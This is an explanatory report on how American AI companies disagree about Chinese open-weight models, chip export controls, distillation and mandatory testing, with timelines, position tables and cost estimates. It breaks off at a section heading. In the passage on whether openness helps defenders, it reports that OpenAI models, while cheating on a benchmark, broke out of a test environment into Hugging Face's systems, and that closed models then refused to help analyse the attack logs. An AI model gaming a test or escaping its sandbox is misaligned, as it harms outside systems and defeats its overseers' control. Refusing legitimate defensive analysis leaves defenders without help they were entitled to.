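# Why AI companies disagree about the threat from Chinese AI, and how the disagreement shapes US policy

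## The companies, the models and the rules in dispute

Chinese companies publish AI models that come close to the best American ones, usually cost less to use, and are free to download. American AI companies disagree about how dangerous this is and have given the US government conflicting advice on how to respond. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that an authoritarian government with better AI than America's could gain permanent military superiority, and wants Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, shares some of these worries. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, has lobbied against limits on selling them to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in July 2026 that American companies should not be afraid to use "excellent" Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Nearly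 200 startups asked the Trump administration that month not to cut off their access to those models.

What a company sells is a better guide to its position on Chinese AI than its size, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out, though a few companies fit that rule badly too. Large firms warn about China more than small ones do, but only as a rough pattern. Nvidia and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, and both oppose some of the restrictions that the warnings support. Some small American developers, such as Arcee AI and Reflection, release downloadable models of their own and so compete directly with the Chinese ones.

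### Closed and open-weight models

The AI models in dispute are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training until the models give useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, so outsiders can use the model only by sending requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs in a data centre. The developer charges for access and can monitor use, refuse requests or shut the service down. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them.

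Press reports often call such models "open source", though strictly that term requires more than published weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but withheld the training data and the full source code, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025). Users can modify such a model, but they don't have the data and code needed to rebuild it.

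Companies on opposite sides of the dispute over open-weight models agree about the main drawback of releasing them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, defends open-weight models but concedes that nobody controls the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, also says in its own statement that a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are released.

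In the summer of 2026, the White House raised a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the government imposed export controls that forced two closed models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). After that, no government could force Kimi K3 offline in the same way, because copies were on other people's computers.

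Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it costs money. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the file comes to 2.8 terabytes, roughly twenty times what fits in the memory of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at a time, which greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the machine still needs quick access to the rest. Most startups would rent that capacity from a cloud provider. Developers need processing power, usually called compute, both to train a model and to run it for every customer, so a free model can still lead to a lot of chip sales.

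In this debate, the frontier means the most capable models at a given time. The lag is the time between the leading American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It doesn't require the other model's weights, so a company can distil a closed model with only a customer's access.

### The rules

Most of the American rules in this dispute are export controls, which govern which goods and technology companies may sell or make available to which foreign users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. For AI, the goods that matter most are advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Fable and Mythos shutdown was unusual because the government applied the same kind of power to an American company's models.

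BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which US exports need a licence. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese AI startups, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that the administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed the same news from Reuters. It dated the panel's approval to 2025 and included a foreign ministry spokesman's complaint that the US stretches the idea of national security too far. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not by itself stop an American startup from downloading a DeepSeek model,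 because the list restricts exports from the US.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its separate list of Chinese military companies, which bars Alibaba from US defence contracts, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026). Startups continued to build with Alibaba's models after the listing.

The rules on what Americans may use are much more limited. According to a letter from Senator Tom Cotton (2026) to the Commerce Secretary, the Pentagon bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and some other federal agencies block it internally. Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wants to extend the prohibition to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. In July 2026 there was also talk of an outright ban on Chinese models, which a White House official dismissed as "baseless speculation".

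Congress can also write export rules itself, often through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Because Congress passes one every year, members attach measures to it that might never get a vote alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a water-resources act, the Fix Our Forests Act and three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Lawmakers were already moving to attach those three bills in July, when Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

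### The companies, by what they sell

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mainly sell access to closed models. They spend heavily on training and recover the money by charging customers for use, so they can lose sales to a free model that is good enough for the job. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, more than OpenAI, and both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Google and OpenAI nevertheless signed the July letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic was the only leading closed-model developer that did not sign.

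OpenAI is the hardest of the three to place. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and that August it released two open-weight models (Fortune, 2025). Yet around the time OpenAI signed the letter, five people close to the discussions said that it and Anthropic had lobbied regulators in Washington with concerns about Chinese open models, according to The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (2026). A company can favour open weights in general and still worry about Chinese ones, and Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter never mentions China.

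Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it gains from nearly every new model, open or closed. It also loses customers whenever the US government tightens export controls. These interests involve it in two disputes, over whether Americans should use Chinese models and how much access China should have to American chips.

Microsoft rents out computing power and also buys AI models for the software it sells, so a cheap model lowers its costs regardless of who made it. According to Cotton's letter, Microsoft was considering DeepSeek as an alternative for Copilot Cowork, one of its AI products for office work.

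Arcee AI and Reflection are American developers of open-weight models, and both were among the 25 original signatories in the version of the letter that appears as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The list later grew to more than 270 names, by Microsoft's count. Their position differs from that of the other small firms because a rule against open weights in general would threaten their business, while a rule against Chinese models alone would remove some of their strongest competitors. Cotton similarly argues that a ban on contractors' use of Chinese models would send a "demand signal for American alternatives". The letter leaves China out, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would think of a rule against Chinese models alone.

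Application startups build products on models that other companies have trained. Many choose Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The nearly 200 firms that wrote to the administration did so through a new group, the Little Tech Association, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. It is uncertain how many startups depend on Chinese models. Cotton cites an estimate of nearly 80% from a report on the website of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, but he doesn't explain in his letter how it was calculated. His individual examples are more certain. The coding company Cursor built an agent on Moonshot's Kimi, and Airbnb, which is no longer a startup, runs a chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen.

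Investors in these startups have much the same interest, since their money helps pay for the models. Y Combinator, which funds companies that are just starting out, signed both the startups' appeal and the broader letter. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed the broader letter. Both firms are partners in the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for small technology companies. The group also signed the broader letter.

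Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are startups, while Alibaba is a large technology group. All four release open-weight models, but they also sell products and services. Moonshot, for example, charges for subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot and offers the underlying technology to businesses. When it announced K3, Moonshot said the model ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

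### Main dates

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, which persuades many observers that a developer with weaker chips can still build strong AI.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI publishes its first open-weight language models since 2019.
- **Late 2025:** Nvidia, with White House support, gets an earlier chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill.
- **8 June 2026:** News breaks that the Pentagon has added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies.
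- **June 2026:** The US government forces Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline.
- **17 June 2026:** Reports emerge that the administration is holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List.
- **Mid-July 2026:** Moonshot announces Kimi K3, and it releases the weights on 27 July.
- **22 July 2026:** The House passes its defence bill, by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026)'s account, and the startups send their letters.
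- **24–27 July 2026:** Nvidia, Microsoft and others publish their letter on open weights, and Anthropic responds with its own statement.
- **8 December 2026:** Negotiators release the final defence bill; The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports the three chip bills in it and a vote expected within days.

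## What each company says the threat is

"The Chinese AI threat" can mean at least five things: that China's government will use superior AI for war and repression, that people anywhere will misuse powerful models once the weights are public, that Chinese models contain hidden flaws or leave their users dependent on China, that Chinese developers steal American work, and that American companies will lose the world market. Someone can believe one of these and reject the rest, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, keeping Nvidia's chips out of China would not protect a Californian startup that has already downloaded a flawed Chinese model.

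### Military superiority and repression

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the fullest version of this claim. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he described two "nightmare scenarios". His main worry was that an authoritarian government with the most powerful models would gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He called the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one.

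Amodei thought the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army, for drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. Its weights would not be open, so a rule about downloads would do nothing to stop it. He wanted the US to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and other workarounds. He reasoned that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake the US without American ones.

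Amodei cited two statements as evidence that the US government shares his concern. In the first, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using stolen AI to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance, which is close to Amodei's point. The second, from the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, described other powers' progress in AI as "challenging US economic competitiveness and national security advantages", a much milder claim than a warning of permanent military superiority.

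OpenAI had made a related claim in March 2025, in a submission to the White House by its vice president of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025). He described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and contrasted democratic with authoritarian AI, but he wrote more about economic rivalry than about weapons. Two of the four advantages he attributed to China came from US state AI laws and copyright limits, which also constrain OpenAI. He wanted to keep existing controls on advanced chips, and suggested extending them to chips for running models at scale and to data centre components.

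Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the assumption behind these warnings. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he said AI was not "a race with an endpoint", since both countries will keep using it indefinitely. If he is right, a lead is less likely to become permanent. He did not explain what would stop an army from exploiting a temporary lead.

Huang has also argued that the US should talk to China about AI instead of trying to block it, because China already has the chips, engineers and compute it needs. He said China makes about 60% of the world's mainstream chips, according to Blockport's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Urges U.S. to Talk With China on AI*. The export controls, however, target the most advanced chips. *Nvidia CEO says he believes China market will open over time* (Nellis, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Nvidia had US licences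 to sell its H200 chips in China but was still waiting for Chinese approval.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French open-weight developer Mistral, also doubts that the controls matter much. He said in January 2026 that China "does well without Nvidia chips", according to the trade news site TahawulTech. The same article quoted Amodei comparing the sale of high-end AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

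### Misuse by anyone who has the weights

In Amodei's other scenario, people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Open weights do matter in this scenario, because developers lose control of the weights once they release them. As Amodei said, the country of origin doesn't matter.

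Even so, he rejected a ban on American companies using open-weight models, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He said such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but "that has never been my goal". He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei partly acknowledged a difficulty with this remedy. He wrote that testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part, and he thought it might because it has its own reasons to prevent AI-made biological weapons. If China declined, the US could enforce the tests only on companies within its reach, and by Amodei's own argument those companies are not the likely attackers. A testing rule could also effectively ban some open models, because a strict regulator might never allow the open release of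 a model that passes only because of safeguards users can remove. Amodei wanted test results to settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument about bans. He told Fortune (*OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative of the*, 2026) that for any model "it's not really about who creates it". He said it mattered more how people evaluate a model, how safe it is and what they use it for.

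The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that closed models aren't safe by default either, since outsiders can breach or misuse them and may not be able to see when they fail. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The companies that signed the letter wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", a phrase that leaves room for later restrictions.

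### Whether openness helps defenders or attackers

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He mainly objected to the signatories' argument that openness improves security.

They had argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also expected many independent teams to find and fix more flaws than one developer could, as has happened with open-source software. Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more. For example, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19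 vaccines.

Amodei overstated the letter's position when he attributed to it the view that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. Microsoft and the other signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable tools. But their conclusion does depend on something like the stronger claim, because defenders' need for a model would be a poor reason to release it if the release helped attackers far more.

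The two sides were also thinking of different kinds of attack. The letter covers cybersecurity and doesn't mention biology. A company can often patch a software flaw within days and send the fix to every user, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Open models could therefore favour defenders in cybersecurity but attackers in biology.

An incident that month gave the signatories some support. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself, Axios reported. Hugging Face needed open models in this case, but developers of closed models could solve that problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access. One incident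 also can't show whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

On the day Amodei's post appeared, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members want regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Huang went further, telling Axios that Anthropic should offer Claude Mythos, a cyber model with restricted access, to "everyone", since open models are available anyway. He preferred testing and rapid fixes to limits on who can use a model.

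Amodei wanted to settle the question with rigorous testing before release. Testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but the benefit to defenders is harder to measure in advance because it depends on which organisations adopt the model and how quickly they fix the flaws it finds.

### Hidden flaws and dependence

OpenAI's 2025 submission contains an early version of the warning about using Chinese models. Lehane wrote that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses carried "significant risk", because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate the models. He called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. He added that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand.

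Lehane conflated the risk to user data with the risk of manipulation. User data is at risk mainly when people use DeepSeek's own app or service, because a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. But that company would still be exposed to manipulation, since a flaw planted in the weights would come with the download. Lehane argued that the Chinese state could demand such manipulation, but gave no example of it having done so.

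He suggested that security rules for data centres in trusted countries could ban Chinese-made equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether he meant all Chinese models or only those that fit the description, but his suggestion applied to data centres, not to every American business. Cotton's later proposal for government contractors is based on the same worry and is also narrower than a general ban.

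OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, repeated the warning at a conference in Dublin in October 2026. She said companies should consider safety and security before adopting Chinese models, and should prefer Western ones for cybersecurity. The state-run Global Times reported her remarks, citing Bloomberg, in *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026). A Chinese expert told the paper that security depends more on how a company deploys a model, isolates its data and controls access than on where the developer is based. Global Times has its own reasons to publish that view, but Huang, who runs an American company, says much the same.

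Huang called it a "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a backdoor. Companies can modify the model and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can access, and outside researchers can inspect it for weaknesses. A sandbox is a good safeguard against a model sending data to China, but it helps less when the model writes software, because the company will eventually run that software outside the sandbox.

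Mistral competes with Chinese developers of open-weight models and American developers of closed ones, and Mensch has warned against depending on either. "We don't think we should rely on open-source Chinese models in critical applications," he said in the January interview that TahawulTech covered. He wanted Europe to be able to train its own. He later argued on LinkedIn that providers of closed models gain "immense leverage" over the businesses that use them. For a European company, relying on OpenAI or Anthropic also means depending on a foreign supplier. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* observed that Mensch's argument about closed models also serves as a pitch for Mistral's products.

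### Theft of American work

The accusation of theft is mostly about distillation. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had disguised their access by going through other companies' services. Google published a report on distillation the same day and Anthropic followed on 23 February, as Mahmood noted in written testimony to the committee. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

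Amodei sees distillation as a security problem as well as a commercial one. It takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly get around chip controls. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. He asked for policies to deter "industrial-scale" operations, and wrote that the open release of the resulting models mattered far less than their state backing.

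Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. China's Commerce Ministry responded to American accusations about the model by denying that Chinese companies have distilled American models. It also argued that distillation is common practice in both countries, according to CSET's summary of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Brockman would not confirm any distillation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

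The American companies disagree less about distillation than their public arguments suggest. Huang called it "fundamental to intelligence", but also said companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy. The open-weights letter asked policymakers not to confuse a widely used technique with misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei endorsed that sentence and said it described the measure he was already proposing.

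They still have to agree on what counts as unacceptable distillation and who should be penalized for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions. Some advocates of open models fear that if the government treats distillation as intellectual property theft, it will also restrict models that developers built independently, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

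### Loss of world markets

In its 2025 submission, OpenAI treated China largely as a competitor for customers. Lehane expected China to use the Belt and Road Initiative, which finances infrastructure abroad, to push countries into adopting systems such as DeepSeek's. He wanted the US to treat every country outside China's small group of allies as a potential market, and to get as many as possible to build on American AI.

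Lehane's proposals started from the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. He would have kept the tiers, moved more countries into the top one and removed the caps on how much compute each could buy. He also wanted the US to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips. Under his plan, export controls would deny China American chips while American diplomats helped sell AI to nearly every other country.

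The open-weights letter is also concerned with how widely American AI spreads, but it reaches a different conclusion. It says American leadership will depend on "a strong, open ecosystem" more than on any single frontier model. On that view, restricting open models would weaken the leadership the government is trying to protect.

The startups in the Little Tech Association made a more practical version of this case. They wrote that American leadership requires both strong American open-weight models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models ...", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They warned that stopping American firms from downloading Chinese models would make American startups less competitive without stopping the models from spreading in other countries, The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*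 reported. One member, Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would instantly put "hundreds of companies" out of business. Founders like Doshi know their own costs, but they also have a strong incentive to make the damage sound large.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sees a threat in open-weight models themselves. He wrote on X that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. He also called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz replied, "What a stupid thing to say" (Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports the exchange).

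Huang saw "zero possibility" of China driving American AI companies out of business. He expected free models to introduce more people to AI, many of whom would later pay for the convenience and better performance of closed services. Companies that buy AI could also benefit from lower prices. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which Catasta thought everyone in the field would welcome. A price cut that reduces Anthropic's revenue saves Replit money, so it hurts the US only if Anthropic's interests count for more than its customers'.

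### Who signed the July letters

The startups wrote first, when the Little Tech Association sent letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kratsios and other officials on Wednesday 22 July 2026. The Next Web counted nearly 200 companies, while Newcomer's *High stakes battle over China policy* counted more than 200 startups and investors, including leaders from Y Combinator, Replit, Proton and Yelp. The association asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Its executive director, Harry Godfrey, wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", meaning the lightest measures that would address real security concerns without raising costs or cutting off access.

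*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared two days later with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Huang shared the letter in his first post on X and added that the world needs both closed and open frontier models.

Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend of 25–26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave a total of 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's list on 3 August included Amazon and SpaceX.

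Amodei wrote in his post that Anthropic had "never advocated" banning open-weight models, although critics took its absence from the list as a sign that it wanted a ban. He also argued that banning American businesses from using these models would fail. He did not rule out every restriction, since mandatory testing could keep a particular model off the market, but the testing would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

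### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI had never opposed open weights as such, although its signature looks like a reversal. In the 2025 submission, Lehane called the choice between open and closed AI "a false choice" and wrote that the US needs both. OpenAI released its own open-weight models that August, and its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented them as a way to help allies build AI on democratic values.

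The larger change was in how the company talked about Chinese models. In March 2025 Lehane treated a model's Chinese origin as a risk in itself. In July 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" and that it showed the need for a "coherent national framework" for evaluating new models quickly, managing their risks and getting powerful tools to cyber defenders. OpenAI did not explain how openness would work within that framework. Brockman's remarks that week fit the newer position, while Friar's advice in October to choose Western models for cybersecurity was closer to the older one.

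OpenAI has changed its position on testing less. In 2025 Lehane proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis and receive protection from state AI laws in return. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill, but not the stricter version that Anthropic had backed weeks earlier. Only the stricter version required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue companies that did not comply.

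### Positions on four remedies

The table records what companies and their executives have said publicly. A dash means the statements discussed above do not cover the point. Several entries for Google, Microsoft and Mistral are based only on their signing the open-weights letter, which is weaker evidence than a statement of their own.

| Company or group | Chip controls | Ban on Chinese or open-weight models | Action on distillation | Mandatory testing |
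|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For, and wants them tighter | Against | For a crackdown on industrial-scale operations | For, covering all sufficiently capable models |
| OpenAI | For (2025) | Suggested barring some Chinese models from trusted countries' data centres (2025); signed the letter against premature restrictions (2026) | Accused DeepSeek of free-riding; signed the letter's call for targeted measures | Voluntary testing (2025); a national framework for evaluation, without details (2026) |
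| Google | — | Signed the letter against premature restrictions | Published its own report on distillation; signed the call for targeted measures | Signed a call for shared evaluation tools, with no mandate |
| Nvidia | Against | Against | Penalties for breaking contracts or violating privacy, but no limits on the technique | Huang favours testing and quick fixes over limits on access |
| Microsoft | — | Against premature restrictions | For targeted legal and commercial measures | Signed a call for shared evaluation tools, with no mandate |
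| Mistral | Mensch doubts that China needs Nvidia's chips | Signed the letter against premature restrictions; advises against Chinese models in critical uses | Signed the call for targeted measures | Signed a call for shared evaluation tools, with no mandate |
| Little Tech Association | — | Against; wants targeted safeguards | — | — |

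## What the companies stand to gain and what they spend on lobbying

Tighter chip controls, a ban on Chinese models, action on distillation and mandatory testing would each make some American companies richer and others poorer. Nobody has measured by how much, but whether a company would gain or lose usually depends on what it sells and what it has to buy.

### How each remedy would change companies' income

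Chip controls hurt Nvidia first, because it loses the Chinese orders it is barred from filling. It loses less when chips are scarce, because it can sell the same chips to other buyers. These include cloud companies and closed-model developers, which may get more chips or a better price. The controls take longer to affect competition. With less compute, Chinese developers would train weaker models or charge more to run them, and American developers of closed models could then keep their prices up. A startup can keep using Chinese weights it has already downloaded, but a year or two later it may have fewer cheap new models to choose from.

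Anthropic has an interest in chip export restrictions as a buyer of computing power as well as a competitor. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company told investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its planned share sale that export restrictions had already affected the worldwide allocation of chips and that further changes could alter the price of computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If prices fell by 1% because fewer chips went to China, Anthropic could save up to $8 billion, though its contracts may already fix much of what it pays.

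A ban on Chinese models would work faster. A startup that runs on Kimi or Qwen would have to switch to either a closed model, which would bring OpenAI or Anthropic a new customer, or an American open-weight model from a company such as Arcee or Reflection. GMT8 Press describes Reflection as targeting companies that want a domestic alternative. Either way, the startup's costs would rise, and its investors would share the loss. Cloud companies and Nvidia would be affected less, because every model needs computing hardware, although higher model prices might reduce AI use.

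According to Zhou, Anthropic also told investors that distillation could let competitors launch products at lower cost. Effective action against distillation would therefore protect Anthropic's prices. Enforcement also has a downside for developers, because checking customers more strictly will turn away some honest ones. For startups, the form of the penalty matters most. If Anthropic sued Moonshot for breach of contract, an American company using Kimi could keep doing so, but sanctions on Moonshot might make using Kimi legally risky. A narrow rule against distillation would benefit American open-weight developers, but a broad one could hurt them because distillation is a common technique that they may use too.

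Mandatory testing costs about the same for each model, regardless of how much revenue it brings in. Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by Mowshowitz's account, could easily pay. A developer that gives away its model weights has less income to cover the tests, and may find them harder to pass because users can remove the safeguards.

| | Tighter chip controls | Ban on Chinese models | Action on distillation | Mandatory testing |
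|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model seller | Gains from weaker rivals and perhaps cheaper chips | Gains customers and can charge more | Gains, less the cost of checking customers | Pays for tests and delays; gains if rivals struggle to pass |
| Chip seller | Loses Chinese sales, some of which it can replace | Little change | Little change | Little change unless testing holds back open models |
| Cloud company | May get more chips; loses some Chinese customers | Rents out machines as before; loses a cheap model for its own software | Little change | Little change |
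| Application startup | Fewer cheap models later | Higher bills and the cost of switching | Loses if sanctions reach a model it uses | Loses any model that fails |
| American open-weight developer | Gains from weaker rivals | Gains customers, but loses its business if the ban covers all open weights | Gains unless the rule covers its own methods | Loses unless exempt |
| Investor | Depends on holdings | Loses on application startups, gains on American model developers | Depends on holdings | Depends on holdings |

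### A startup's monthly bill

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) gave late-August list prices of $10 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. A startup that generates 10 billion tokens a month would pay $100,000 for Sonnet 5 and $44,000 for GLM-5.2. Choosing GLM-5.2 would save it $672,000 a year, enough to employ several people.

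Both bills overstate the cost of most real workloads because they price every token as output. Developers usually charge less for input than for output, and coding tools process a lot of input. Sonnet 5 is also not Anthropic's most powerful model, so a startup that needs Fable 5 would have to compare different prices. Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* said American customers pay nine times more per workload, so the ratio varies widely with the models and the task.

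The cheaper model may also need more tokens to do the same job. If GLM-5.2 needed about 2.3 times as many as Sonnet 5, the saving would disappear, and it would disappear sooner if staff had to correct more mistakes. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, told Liu that GLM-5.2 matched Claude for around 70% of his daily work. A startup with the same experience might send 70% of its tokens to GLM-5.2 and the rest to Sonnet 5, for a bill of $60,800. The startup would still save a lot, and Anthropic would lose most of its business.

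Hosting and security add costs that a price list doesn't show. Li ran the model on his own server, so he paid for hardware rather than by the token. Renting machines from an American host to keep data from Z.ai may cost more or less than Z.ai's own service. Someone also has to review the model for security and test the software it writes. This work costs about the same at any volume, so a startup that uses a tenth as many tokens, and saves only $5,600 a month, might reasonably decide not to switch. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argued that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is so embedded in customers' development and compliance systems that a better or cheaper model would not easily replace it.

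Customers have nevertheless complained about the cost of Claude. Matt Rogers, head of the household-technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI seemed less worried for a while. Around the time of GPT-5.5, a person familiar with its thinking said price pressure was not among its ten main concerns, according to Vested Finance.

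By the end of August, OpenAI had announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic had dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Liu attributed these decisions to Chinese competition. That is probably part of the reason, but OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and developers often cut prices when they find cheaper ways to run a model.

Chinese developers have gained a larger share of usage than of spending. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, eight of the ten most used models in August were Chinese, but Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. OpenRouter's customers have chosen to shop around, so they are probably more price-sensitive than the large companies that provide much of Anthropic's income.

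### Where commercial interest explains a position, and where it doesn't

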